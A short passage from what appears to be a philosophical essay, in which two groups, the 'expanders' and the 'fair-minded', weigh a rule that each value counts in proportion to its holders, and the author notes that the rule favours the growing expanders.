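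The expanders and the fair-minded could try the same exercise, with each group asking what rule it would want the other to follow when the other was in the majority. The fair-minded would want the later expanders not to exclude fairness just because they were the majority. The expanders would want the same restraint from the fair-minded majority at the start. So they might agree that neither majority may exclude the other's value, and that each value should always count in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

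This agreement treats the two groups alike, but it benefits the expanders much more. The fair-minded give up their only chance to stop expansion while they are strong enough. In return, fairness will always carry some weight. But if the expanders keep growing at the same rate, only about 4 per cent of the community will be fair-minded after ten generations.
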